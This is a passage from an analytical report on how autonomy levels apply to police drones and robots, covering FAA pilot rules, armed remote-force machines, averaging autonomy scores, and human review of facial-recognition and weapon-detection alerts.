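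JARUS would also reserve the word "autonomy" for systems that operate entirely without human intervention, which would exclude most police drones. EU Drone Port explains this restriction, but a few paragraphs later it calls the "drone-in-a-box" an autonomous surveillance system. It also gives the drone-in-a-box as an example of Level 4, assigning one level to a whole system, which the method was meant to avoid.

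### One flight on all three

Suppose a caller reports a man trying car doors. An operator accepts the call and clicks on the address. A drone leaves its dock and flies there, steering around a crane on the way. The operator points the camera, picks out a man and tells the software to follow him. When officers arrive, the drone returns to its dock. The operator doesn't have to watch the flight but must respond if the drone raises an alert.

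This flight is Level 4 on Radovic's scale because the drone finds its own way around obstacles and follows a person, although the dock alone would suggest 3+. On Exyn's scale, avoiding the crane only requires Level 3. The flight reaches Level 4 if the drone can land safely when something fails and the operator doesn't respond. A salesperson could therefore use Radovic's scale to call the drone Level 4 even if an engineer correctly called it Level 3 on Exyn's. Exyn's distinction is more useful to a police force because it depends on whether someone must always be available to rescue the drone.

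The JARUS method gives no single answer. The levels below come from one reasonable way of applying it, including to steps that an aviation regulator would have little reason to grade.

| Step | Who does it | JARUS level | In Exyn's flight task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the call | Operator, with call details on a screen | 1 | No |
| Choosing the destination | Operator | 0 | No |
| Flying there and avoiding the crane | Software | 4 | Yes |
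| Pointing the camera | Operator, with motors that respond to commands | 2 | No |
| Choosing whom to follow | Operator | 0 | No |
| Keeping up with the man | Software | 4 | Yes |
| Judging what he is doing | Operator | 0 | No |
| Returning and docking | Software | 4 | Yes |

Kumar and colleagues explicitly exclude choosing the destination and waypoints from the flight task, much as SAE excludes trip planning from driving. This drone's high level reflects only its automated flying, while the operator does all the police work.

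An early Chula Vista flight rates very differently on these scales from the newer one. If the teleoperator steered a GPS-stabilised drone by hand throughout, the flight was Level 1 on Radovic's scale, and Level 2 on Exyn's if the drone could also return by itself. But on both flights, a person decided whether to launch and whom to watch.

### Who is the pilot?

American aviation rules use roles instead of autonomy levels. Under Part 107, which covers most small commercial and government drones, each flight has a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for it and has final authority over it. This person must be able to direct the drone but doesn't have to steer it. In Chula Vista, from the start, the remote pilot in command was the person on the roof, while the teleoperator at headquarters normally flew the drone.

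A pilot in command needs a federal certificate, which requires a written exam but no flying test. Police forces therefore add their own training, and Miami Beach requires at least 80 hours.

Part 107 also normally requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. Flying "beyond visual line of sight" (BVLOS) requires an individual waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Police forces can instead get a public-safety waiver under a different set of rules, Part 91. The FAA simplified the process for this waiver in April 2025 and now approves most applications within a week. Approval often took months before the change.

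A drone that has to stay in sight can usually fly no more than 1.5 miles from its base. A waiver to fly out of sight can extend that to 3 miles or more, which at least quadruples the area the drone can cover. The waiver can also remove the need for people to watch for helicopters, which can cut staffing costs. Chula Vista was paying about $400,000 a year to staff four launch sites.

On August 7, 2025, the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, to make BVLOS flights routine for approved operators, including those in public safety. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the agency sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on December 3, four days before Congress's deadline. The FAA has not published the final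 text, which may differ from the proposal.

The proposal would create two roles for operators that need a full operating certificate. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety and security, and a flight coordinator, who directly oversees the aircraft and intervenes if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate.

Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, compares the coordinator to a traditional pilot in command but notes that simplified controls would limit what the coordinator could do. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), drone operators told the FAA that this would in effect rule out hands-on flying, because coordinators would give high-level commands to an automated system. The company DroneUp opposes dropping the remote pilot and considers the term "flight coordinator" too ambiguous. If the final rule keeps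 these limits, Miami Beach could not fly most of its missions under Part 108 the way it does now, and any force that wanted to use Part 108 would have to automate its flying.

### One pilot and four drones

Part 107 does not let one person act as remote pilot in command of more than one drone at a time, but the FAA can waive this limit. Under the draft Part 108, the FAA would judge proposals for flying several drones case by case. In *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, Autonomy Global interprets the draft as allowing one supervisor to oversee a fleet in some settings, such as routine inspections of energy substations, but only one drone in others. ("NPRM" means notice of proposed rulemaking.) Emergency calls are neither routine nor scheduled, so it isn't clear how many drones the FAA would let a police coordinator oversee.

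Suppose the FAA allows a police pilot to fly four drones at once, all on calls. The pilot looks at each drone in turn for 15 seconds and spends the first 5 working out where it is and what is happening. Each drone then gets 10 seconds of useful attention a minute and goes unwatched for 45 seconds at a stretch.

Suppose two of a pilot's four drones need help at once. One raises an alert about an approaching helicopter. The other has been following a man who ran from a stolen car, and it loses him under some trees. The pilot deals with the helicopter first, which takes 30 seconds. By then, a man running at 3 metres a second has gone 90 metres. The pilot spends another 20 seconds looking for him, so the remaining two drones get no attention for at least 50 seconds. If somebody draws a knife during an argument below one of those drones, the pilot may not see it.

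How often this happens depends on how much help the drones need. If each needs the pilot's full attention 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two need it at any given moment is

1 − 0.9⁴ − (4 × 0.1 × 0.9³) ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

If each drone needs it 25% of the time, the chance rises to about 26%. Both figures are probably too low, because a gust of wind or a network failure would affect several drones at once.

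Better software can let a pilot ignore a drone for longer without endangering the aircraft, for example by making it avoid helicopters and hover in uncertain situations. But these features don't find a man under trees or warn anyone about a knife. Automation can therefore justify giving a pilot more drones on flight-safety grounds, even though each call then gets less of the pilot's attention.

The pilot would still be the remote pilot in command of all four flights, because that title depends on who is responsible, not on how closely they are watching. The FAA's proposal would require operators to record when each flight took place and who was assigned to it. An auditor could tell from these records that one person had four drones in the air at 9:15, but not how long that person had looked at each one.

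A police force could avoid much of this problem by having different people fly the drones and watch the video. Miami Beach assigns at least two people to its programme, one to fly the drone and study the scene and another to handle the radio. A force with four drones could have one pilot and four people watching the video. "One pilot to four drones" would describe both this arrangement and an overstretched pilot working alone, so a council considering such a programme should also ask how many people will watch the video.

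### What the levels leave out

The flight to the man trying car doors would keep the same level on Radovic's and Exyn's scales even if software took over the decision to launch or the choice of whom to follow, because the flying would be the same. The person under the drone has good reason to care about both decisions and about what the camera records.

The decision to launch depends partly on where the drones are. Brookhaven's two bases cover about half the city. The police chose the sites using maps of calls from the public and of officer-initiated incidents. Using only the officer-initiated incidents could have sent drones wherever the police already spent their time, but the department found that the two maps matched. Asheville, North Carolina, also uses docks on the roofs of private businesses, such as department stores, which get security benefits and aerial data in return. This saves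 the city money, but coverage then depends partly on which businesses want a dock. CJTTEC warns that launch sites and unclear rules about which calls get a drone can introduce bias.

Recording affects people who have nothing to do with the call, because a drone may pass over hundreds of gardens on its way to one address. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to filming on the way there and back. King and colleagues found that some forces have stopped filming on the return, some still record the outward flight, and others let the teleoperator decide when to start. A camera that starts recording automatically at take-off would not change the drone's level on any of the three scales, since it does not affect how the drone flies.

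These scales were built mostly for flight safety. The JARUS document includes a method for assessing how automation affects safety, and aviation regulators need to know who will act when a drone loses its connection or meets a helicopter. A falling drone can injure someone whether or not the police had a good reason to launch it. If the same number also had to cover privacy and suspicion, it would be a worse measure of flight safety.

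Other rules also cover the police decisions. At least 18 states require a warrant for police drone surveillance, with exceptions for emergencies. Montgomery County, Maryland, bans face recognition and sound recording by its drones. Like Brookhaven and Chula Vista, it also prohibits random surveillance and arming the drones. None of these rules depends on a level of autonomy. It would be a mistake to treat a flying level as a description of the whole programme, as a city might if it announced a "Level 4 police drone" without further detail.

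Flying decisions are harder to separate from policing decisions than this reply suggests, however. Staff consider both the wind and the crime when deciding whether to launch, and software that made the decision would have to do the same. Exyn's scale also mixes the two. It excludes the choice of destination from the flight task, but at the top of Level 4 the drone can change its mission. In Kumar and colleagues' example, a search drone finds a survivor, judges whether the person needs urgent attention and decides whether to stop searching and fetch medical help. Police staff already make a similar choice when they divert a drone mid-flight to a more serious call. If software made that choice, it might count as better flying on Exyn's scale, but the caller who lost the drone would probably see it as a decision about whose emergency mattered more.

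## What level has a robot that moves by itself but whose force is operated by a person?

Several companies have designed drones that can ram a person or fire something at them, and say that a human decides when the drone does so. If software flies the drone, a single level has to describe a machine whose movement is highly automated but whose use of force is hardly automated. The problem is easier to see when such a drone is compared with a robot that has no autonomy, such as the one Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016.

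### Dallas

After shooting the five officers on July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson took cover at El Centro College. Police negotiated with him by phone for several hours without success, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). The police chief, David Brown, then decided to use a bomb-disposal robot. An operator steered it to a brick wall opposite Johnson's side, and police detonated the explosive it was carrying. True Crime News' *How police used robot, explosives to take out Dallas sniper* reports that the robot had cost $151,000 and had only minor damage to its arm after the blast.

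AlterNet (2016) notes that the police first called the robot a Remotec F-5, but Brown later identified it as a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1. Whichever model it was, people did all the work. Police didn't need the robot to identify Johnson. Brown said in KERA News' *Robot Used By Dallas Police To Kill Gunman Sparks Debate* (2016) that they already knew from negotiating with him that he was a suspect.

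All three families of scale put this robot at or near the bottom. Its functions were at about level 1 of Sheridan's ten, a human was in the loop, and nothing about its driving would count as automation under J3016. The average level of its four functions would also be about 1, which would be a fair description. Yet this was the first robot that American police deliberately used to kill someone. A low level means that people make the decisions, which can include the decision to kill.

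San Francisco later considered whether to let its police do the same. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that the city's supervisors voted 8 to 3 in late 2022 to allow remote-controlled robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and police had no alternative. The city changed its policy the same year to ban deadly force by robot, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). A limit on autonomy would not have settled the argument, because it was about killing by remote control.

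### Remote force on machines that partly move themselves

The clearest case of automated movement with remote force is the Chinese AnBot, which patrols by itself but grabs or shocks people only on an operator's command. American companies have also promised to keep people in control of force. *Policing Police Robots* reports that a vice president of iRobot, a robot maker that once partnered with the stun-gun company Taser, said there was "no way" iRobot would let a robot use force on its own.

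In June 2022 Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced that it was developing a Taser light enough for a small drone. A person would pilot the drone remotely and decide whether to fire, but the company was also writing targeting algorithms to help aim, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022). Nine of the 13 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned over the plan. Police Magazine reported that the company then paused it. By April 2023 Axon was again describing less-lethal robots as a long-term opportunity, according to The Markup (2023).

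Wrap, a company that sells restraint devices, has since designed the MERLIN-Interdictor, which fires a Kevlar cord from a drone to restrain someone. DroneXL (2025) reports that a human pilot decides when to release the cord. Wrap opened pre-orders in November 2025 and estimated that it would ship the first units in the second quarter of 2026. HSToday's *Wrap and Mithril Defense Showcase Drone-to-Human Interdiction Testing* describes a controlled field trial in Austin, Texas.

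Wrap's customers supply the drone, so the device has no fixed level for movement. A police force could in principle fit it to a drone that an officer flies by hand, as Miami Beach usually does, or to one that mostly flies itself, as Redmond's do. The operator would fire the cord in both cases. Both cities use drones from Skydio, whose chief executive, Adam Bry, said in 2026 that the company had been misguided to write policies against arming its drones. Bry was answering a question about the military, but EFF worries that police could arm the drones too.

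Mithril Defense, where Wrap held its trial, has its own system for schools, called Campus Guardian Angel. The drones are stored in boxes on the ceiling. According to FindLaw, when a teacher presses a panic button or raises an alarm through an app, a pilot in Austin releases a drone and flies it towards the attacker. The drone can sound a siren, flash a strobe light, spray pepper gel or ram the attacker. Blad (2026) reported in May that eight schools in Florida and Georgia planned to test the drones. The first, Deltona High School in Florida, has 1,700 students and planned to install 39 drones. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that they were in place by October and that the company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds.

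Accounts conflict on how much of this flying is automated. American Grit describes a drone that uses the school's floor plans to navigate to the alert autonomously. But CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* describes pilots guiding the drones through corridors at up to 50 miles an hour. The Texas Tribune's *Photos* also describes remote pilots, and shows a member of the control-room team mapping a route during an exercise. The accounts of piloted flight are better supported, so these drones probably have less automated movement than many unarmed police drones.

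The Washington Times (2025) reports that only a sworn school district officer may authorise force. If the company is to act within seconds of reaching an attacker, the officer has to answer almost at once or give permission in advance. In an AFP article that Dawn published, a Mithril director said that if the attacker is shooting people, "we go straight to" ramming or pepper gel. Level 1 means that a human makes the decision, but it doesn't specify which human. Here the pilot and the person who can authorise force may be in different states.

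Haiti has the deadliest of these programmes. Since March 2025 its security forces have attacked gangs with quadcopters carrying explosives, often in crowded parts of the capital. Human Rights Watch counted more than 1,200 deaths, including 43 adult civilians and 17 children (Reuters, 2026). Controllers follow the suspects by live video. Even so, in September 2025 drones aimed at a party that gang members were attending killed four children playing in the street nearby (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

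| Machine | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas robot | Almost nothing | Drive, identify the target, decide to kill and detonate the bomb |
| AnBot | Patrols | Command the arm and the shock tool |
| Axon's paused Taser drone | Helps with aiming | Fly the drone and decide whether to fire |
| Wrap's cord launcher | Depends on the drone | Decide whether to fire, and fire |
| Campus Guardian Angel | Steadies the drone | Raise the alarm, fly, authorise force and apply it |

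Police forces may not buy many of these machines. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that companies had offered police departments special explosives for ending sieges and body cameras with face recognition, but the departments hadn't wanted them. A force that buys an armed drone, though, will need to describe it to a council or a court, and judging by the table, one level won't be enough.

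### Averaging the levels

One way to get a single number is to score each function and average the scores. Suppose a security company uses Sheridan's ten levels to compare two ground robots that both carry pepper gel.

Robot A patrols by itself and tells the guard where it has been only if asked (level 8). It detects people by itself and then alerts the guard (level 7). It recommends which person to deal with (level 4), but the guard aims and fires the gel without help (level 1).

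Robot B proposes each move, identification and choice of person, and acts once the guard approves (level 5 for all three). It recommends when to use the gel, but the guard has to fire it (level 4).

| Function | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 8 | 5 |
| Detection | 7 | 5 |
| Selection | 4 | 5 |
| Force | 1 | 4 |
| Mean | 5 | 4.75 |

By this measure Robot A is slightly more autonomous than Robot B. But its mean is misleading even on its own, because none of its functions is at level 5. Its scores range from 1 to 8, so a buyer who heard only "level 5" would expect more supervision of its patrols and more automation of its gel than there is.

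The comparison is also unreliable. Sheridan's levels are in order, but the numbers don't measure the distance between them. Someone else could give the same steps different numbers without changing the order. Suppose level 1 stays at 1, level 4 becomes 6, level 5 becomes 7, level 7 becomes 7.5 and level 8 stays at 8. Neither robot has changed, and every step still ranks above the one before it. The means are now

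Robot A: (8 + 7.5 + 6 + 1) ÷ 4 ≈ 5.6

Robot B: (7 + 7 + 7 + 6) ÷ 4 = 6.75

Robot B is now much more autonomous than Robot A. The new numbers raise the old levels 4 and 5 by two points each. This lifts all four of Robot B's scores, but only one of Robot A's rises enough to matter, since its 7 gains just half a point.

A mean is meaningful only if equal differences between the numbers stand for equal differences in the world. Temperatures meet this condition because every degree on a given scale is the same size, so a week that is warmer on average than another in Celsius is also warmer in Fahrenheit. The steps between the ten levels are unequal, because some change who controls a decision and others change only how much the guard finds out, but the original mean counts each step as the same amount of autonomy.

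Giving force more weight in the average doesn't help, since a weighted average makes the same assumption. A company could ask experts how large each step is and space the numbers accordingly. But the experts would first have to agree on what to measure, such as risk to the public or work saved for the guard, and the answers would probably differ. Even with perfect spacing, a high score for one function would offset a low score for another. If Robot A's maker automated the gel and made the patrols manual, the mean could stay the same, even though the robot would now control the use of force against the people it met.

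Some comparisons between the robots hold however the levels are numbered, as long as their order stays the same. Robot A has more automation than Robot B in movement and detection, and less in selection and force. Robot A also has both the highest and the lowest of the two robots' scores. Someone worried about unattended patrols has reason to prefer Robot B, while someone worried about software encouraging a guard to use force has reason to prefer Robot A. Keeping the four scores separate preserves these differences.

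### Sorting robots by who decides to use force

Instead of averaging, one could classify a robot by its most serious decision. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, does this for American police, with three categories:

- **Remotely operated:** a person steers the robot and uses its tools.
- **Semi-autonomous:** a person and the robot's computer share the work, but a person decides whether to use armed force.
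- **Fully autonomous:** the robot can respond to changing circumstances and act without human input, including by using force.

Sinclair's example of a semi-autonomous machine is close to Robot A. An officer arrives at a domestic violence call and launches a small drone from the car boot. The drone keeps itself at the best distance from the officer. A colleague at the police station watches its video and can use any tools it carries, but doesn't have to fly it.

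Sinclair then proposes that the more autonomous a robot is, the less deadly its weapons should be. A remotely operated or semi-autonomous robot working with a human partner could reasonably use force, including deadly force, when the law would allow an officer to. A fully autonomous robot with a human partner could use only tools designed to be less lethal, such as pepper spray or a Taser. It could not carry a gun or be programmed to use deadly force.

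Sinclair acknowledges that less-lethal weapons sometimes kill. The proposal's permission for autonomous robots also assumes software that can judge a scene at least as well as a patrol officer, which is a lot to assume. The proposal is stricter about high-flying surveillance drones. It would ban them from using any force, even when a person fires the weapon, on the grounds that such drones would make the police more like an army.

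Robot A is semi-autonomous under this scheme because the guard decides whether to fire. If police used it alongside an officer, Sinclair's rules could allow it to carry a gun. But applying the inverse relationship to its movement, which is at level 8, would allow it only mild weapons, if any. The rule gives a clear answer only because Sinclair has said which decision counts.

The "inverse" relationship also has a single threshold rather than a gradual change, and a robot crosses it when it can decide to use force itself. Remotely operated and semi-autonomous robots may carry the same weapons, so automating a robot's movement makes no difference to its permission. Robot B gets the same permission as Robot A because a guard makes the final decision for both, even though only Robot B's software recommends force.

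Under these rules, how police deploy Robot A matters more than its category. Sinclair would not let robots patrol alone, whether or not a person was operating them, partly because people build trust with officers and may not build it with machines. A police force could not, for example, send Robot A around a neighbourhood by itself at night, even unarmed. The rules are harder to apply to the school drones. They respond to emergencies and do not patrol, but they are meant to arrive before the police, so they may have no human partner when the pilot uses force.

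### Why movement and force are hard to separate

Sinclair's categories treat moving a robot and using its weapon as separate jobs. In the domestic violence example, however, the software chooses where the drone hovers, and the operator has to use force from there. If a man standing side-on to the drone raises a phone in his far hand, the operator sees only his elbow going up, though the phone would be visible from three metres to the left.

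The robot's distance from the suspect also matters. If it stops too close, its gel spray could injure someone's eyes, and if it stops too far away, the spray could miss and hit a bystander. Software that keeps the robot at a good distance from the officer may still put it too close to the suspect or too far away.

Robot A's approach could also create the situation in which the guard uses force. Suppose it rolls up to a man in a dark yard and stops a metre away, and he is frightened and shoves it. The guard, who has just opened the alert, sees a man attacking the robot and fires the gel. Force is still at level 1 because the guard alone decided to fire, but the software determined how and when the robot approached, and the guard never saw what led to the shove.

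A remote operator sees only what the sensors send. EFF argues that an officer on the scene will generally know more about the dangers, and about the chances of calming the situation, than someone miles away at a laptop. National School Safety and Security Services, a consultancy, asks how a remote operator of the school drones would tell the attacker from an armed school officer or someone trying to stop the attack. EFF adds that it isn't clear whether the drones can see behind them, where pupils may be fleeing shots the attacker fires at the drone.

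Sinclair is more hopeful about remote operators. Operators can usually only see and hear, but a robot's cameras and microphones may be better than a person's eyes and ears, and an operator in no danger may take more time to decide. Ethics experts quoted by The Markup worry that distance will instead make operators feel less responsible and use more force. They point to research on military drones, where targets appear as figures on a screen and teams often make the decisions. Neither prediction is based on a record of police operators using force remotely. The effect might also depend on the emergency, since a pilot with 15 seconds to stop a school shooting has little time to deliberate, even from a safe place.

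A robot's movement can itself be a use of force. In the Lubbock standoff, the officer who had released the tear gas also drove the robot onto the suspect, as The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas* describes. If software had been steering, the robot could have pinned him without anyone deciding to use force. *Policing Police Robots* describes a hypothetical swarm of small robots that stops a suspect by surrounding him. Such a swarm could hold someone in place without firing anything, and a designer who scored the surrounding only as movement would overlook that use of force.

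When a drone rams someone, there is little separation between movement and force, even with a human pilot. At 50 miles an hour a drone covers about 11 metres in half a second, roughly the lag that Cummings gives between a person's brain and muscles. To react before impact, a pilot has to recognise that the figure ahead is a teacher from at least that far away, and any delay in the video adds to the distance.

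### The decision that law and blame attach to

Defenders of a separate score for force can reply that the decision to use force is still what matters to a court. American courts ask whether an officer's use of force was objectively reasonable. Sinclair explains that, under the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Graham v. Connor*, they consider how serious the offence was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether the suspect was resisting or trying to escape. These factors concern the suspect and the officer's decision to use force, not who or what moved the robot into position.

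Companies also assign responsibility to the person who decides on force. Under Axon's 2022 plan, a human would make that decision and accept legal and moral responsibility for it. People tend to blame whoever made the decision, too. After Dallas, they argued about Brown's choice to use the bomb, and few would have cared if the robot had navigated the corridor by itself.

Ordinary policing also supports the reply. An officer whose partner has parked too close to a suspect is still responsible for firing. A remote operator has even less excuse, because someone who isn't there can't claim self-defence. If the camera doesn't show what is in the suspect's hand, the operator can usually wait, move the robot or leave the decision to officers on the scene. A bad angle is then a reason not to fire, and the decision still belongs to the operator rather than the software.

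This reply works well for Robot A's pepper gel if the guard can take over the steering before firing. It works less well if someone else is in danger and waiting could lead to a death. It also fails when software drives a robot into someone, because there may be no human decision for the court to judge. In that case the movement should be rated under force, and Robot A's score for force would no longer be 1.

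How the operator came to see the scene also matters legally. Sinclair suggests that courts could consider sensor quality, signal delay, the information the operator relied on and how well the operator worked with the officer present. Automated positioning affects several of these. The operator would still be the person on trial, but either side could use the software's choice of position as evidence.

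### Dividing movement itself

The Policing Project's proposed framework would let a robot make some navigation decisions alone, such as those needed to avoid obstacles or hazards. Human operators would decide where the robot patrols and how it interacts with people. If an algorithm suggests an area to patrol, a human would have to be in the loop for the decision to send the robot there. Only human operators could hold two-way conversations, and they would give their name and agency at the start. The robot could still broadcast general announcements in an emergency.

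Under these rules, Robot A could steer itself around a bin but could not choose which street to patrol or decide to approach the man in the yard. All three are kinds of movement, so a single movement score of 8 would hide the difference between them. The framework handles the frightened man's case better than Sinclair's categories do, because a person would have to decide whether to approach him as well as whether to use the gel.

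The boundary between avoiding a hazard and interacting with a person is not always clear, since a person can also be an obstacle. A robot that swerves around a pedestrian is avoiding a hazard, and one that stops in front of him is interacting with him, but the pedestrian may not be able to tell the difference. A robot that follows someone while keeping two metres away is doing both. The framework calls only for a "reasonable degree of control". It says that courts may not yet have defined this and suggests research on how people work with robots as a guide.

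It also calls for audit logs that automatically record the operators' commands. After a dispute over the pepper gel, such a log would show who fired and when. To show why the robot was a metre from the man, it would also have to record the moves that the software made by itself.

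## Is a person who confirms a machine's detection in control?

In many police and security systems, software flags a person, an object or a movement, and nobody is supposed to respond until a human confirms the alert. This confirmation is the usual way of keeping a human in the loop when cameras watch thousands of people at once. How much control it gives depends on how often the software is wrong, how well the person can check it and what happens when they reject an alert, none of which a level of automation records.

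### Where people confirm alerts

On the US border with Mexico, Anduril's surveillance towers use radar to scan for movement. When something moves, a camera turns towards it and software classifies it, for instance as a person, a vehicle or an animal. Border agents receive an alert and decide whether anyone should go and look.

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland uses software from Omnilert to search images from existing security cameras for anything that resembles a firearm. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that safety staff review each alert immediately and either validate or cancel it. They notify the police only if they validate it.

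Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and raises an alert if these are close enough to the numbers for someone on the list. In London, officers then examine the two images and decide what to do, if anything, according to the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes a newer version, with cameras on lampposts, staff watching remotely and officers waiting nearby. Knightscope's patrol robots similarly flag people or number plates to a guard.

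All these systems have a human in the loop and are at about level 4 or 5 of Sheridan's ten levels. If the software shows a match and an officer walks over, the software is making a suggestion, which is level 4. If pressing "confirm" automatically sends the alert to a police dispatcher, the system is at level 5.

These levels describe only what happens to the people the software flags. It clears everyone else by itself. In London the software immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't match and blurs their faces on the officers' screens. This protects their privacy, but it also prevents an officer watching the screen from spotting a wanted man the software has missed. The software's decision to ignore him is much closer to level 10 than to level 4.

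### How many approved alerts are right?

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a weapon-detecting camera and 10 of them are armed. If the software detects 90% of the armed people and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Only about 8% of its alerts are right, despite the low false-alarm rate, because nearly everyone who walks past is unarmed.

A reviewer now looks at each alert. The table compares a reviewer who approves every alert with two who each approve 95% of the true alerts but different numbers of false ones.

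| Reviewer | True alerts approved | False alerts approved | Share of approved alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Approves half of the false alerts | 8.55 | 50 | 15% |
| Approves a tenth of the false alerts | 8.55 | 10 | 46% |

The system has the same autonomy level in every row, but the police would confront about 50 unarmed people if the second reviewer checked the alerts and about 10 if the third did. Even with the third reviewer, officers answering an approved alert are slightly more likely to meet someone unarmed than someone with a gun, and they ought to know this before they arrive.

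Odds make it easier to see what the reviewer contributes. Before the scan, the odds that a given person is armed are 10 to 99,990. An alert multiplies them by 900, because the software flags 90% of armed people and 0.1% of unarmed people. Approval then multiplies them by the share of true alerts the reviewer approves divided by the share of false ones. For the third reviewer this is 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, so the odds after approval are

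(10 ÷ 99,990) × 900 × 9.5 ≈ 0.86, or a probability of about 46%.

The second reviewer's multiplier is only 1.9. A reviewer who approves every alert has a multiplier of 1 and adds no information, though the log would record a human decision for each alert.

The result also depends on how many people at the site are armed. If only one of the 100,000 people were armed, only about 8% of the alerts approved by the same careful reviewer, using the same software, would be correct. A trial at a site with many armed people could therefore give a school far too much confidence in its alerts.

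### Facial recognition in London

London's police have used live facial recognition long enough to show how much these numbers can change. Fussey and Murray (2019) studied early tests for the University of Essex in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the software got only eight of 42 matches right across six trials. Police wrongly stopped some of the people it had misidentified, so the officers' check did not catch all its mistakes. The Metropolitan Police, which had commissioned the study, attacked the findings.

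The software now makes far fewer false matches. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. That is a false alert for about 0.0003% of faces, roughly 1/300 of the rate in the invented example. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. An officer who approved every match in 2025 would have been right more than 99% of the time. The 2019 study no longer reflects the software's accuracy.

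An officer still has to decide what to do after a correct match. The Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts in 2025, or 0.56% of all alerts, which implies a total of roughly 2,100, but South East Londoner reports only 1,010 arrests that year. Some people are on the watchlist because officers want to check that they are obeying a court order. The software can recognise them, but someone has to find out whether they have done anything wrong.

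The police figures also give a rough idea of how well officers filter out mistakes. The software wrongly flagged 10 people in the year to September 2025. Officers spoke to six of them, each for less than five minutes, did not stop the other four, and arrested none of the ten. If officers passed over those four because they rejected the matches, they let through 60% of the false alerts, more than the second reviewer in the table did. But ten cases are too few to establish a rate, and a short conversation may itself be a reasonable way to check a match. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, eight of the ten were black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant.

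An earlier stop, in February 2024, went worse. The system mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey record that officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The officers noticed the likely mistake, as a human in the loop is supposed to, but this did little to help Thompson because the alert had in effect left him to prove that he was someone else. He later received a settlement. In April 2026 the court rejected a wider challenge to the force's policy, which concerned how much discretion the policy gave officers and not whether this stop was justified.

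A system can have a low false-match rate and still find few wanted people. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, got one false match and made no arrests directly from the technology. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, about 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media. The rail system's false-match rate was at least as low as the Metropolitan Police's, so the difference in arrests probably has more to do with who was on the watchlists and who walked past.

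A longer watchlist also gives officers more mistakes to catch, because the software compares each face with more people. Biometric Update reports that an evaluation for Essex Police, a force east of London, found about one false match for every 5,700 faces with 18,000 images on the list, and one for every 57,000 with 1,800 images. For 100,000 passers-by, this would be about 18 false alerts with the longer list and two with the shorter one. A police force could therefore make its reviewers' work much harder by adding names, without changing the software or its level of automation.

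### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a guard to stop the wrong man because of an alert (an error of commission) or to overlook a man with a knife because there was no alert (an error of omission). People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from software.

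In the largest experiment on this subject, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds, each with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They answered, and in most rounds they then saw advice that the survey attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and they could keep or change their answer.

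People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make a reviewer trust it more, at least until they learn more.

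These percentages, however, include changes from wrong answers to right ones. On average, participants had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much.

In the follow-up study *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured the mistakes themselves. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the civilians switched to a wrong answer from the AI 9.0% of the time and the cadets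 3.9%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% and 8.3%.

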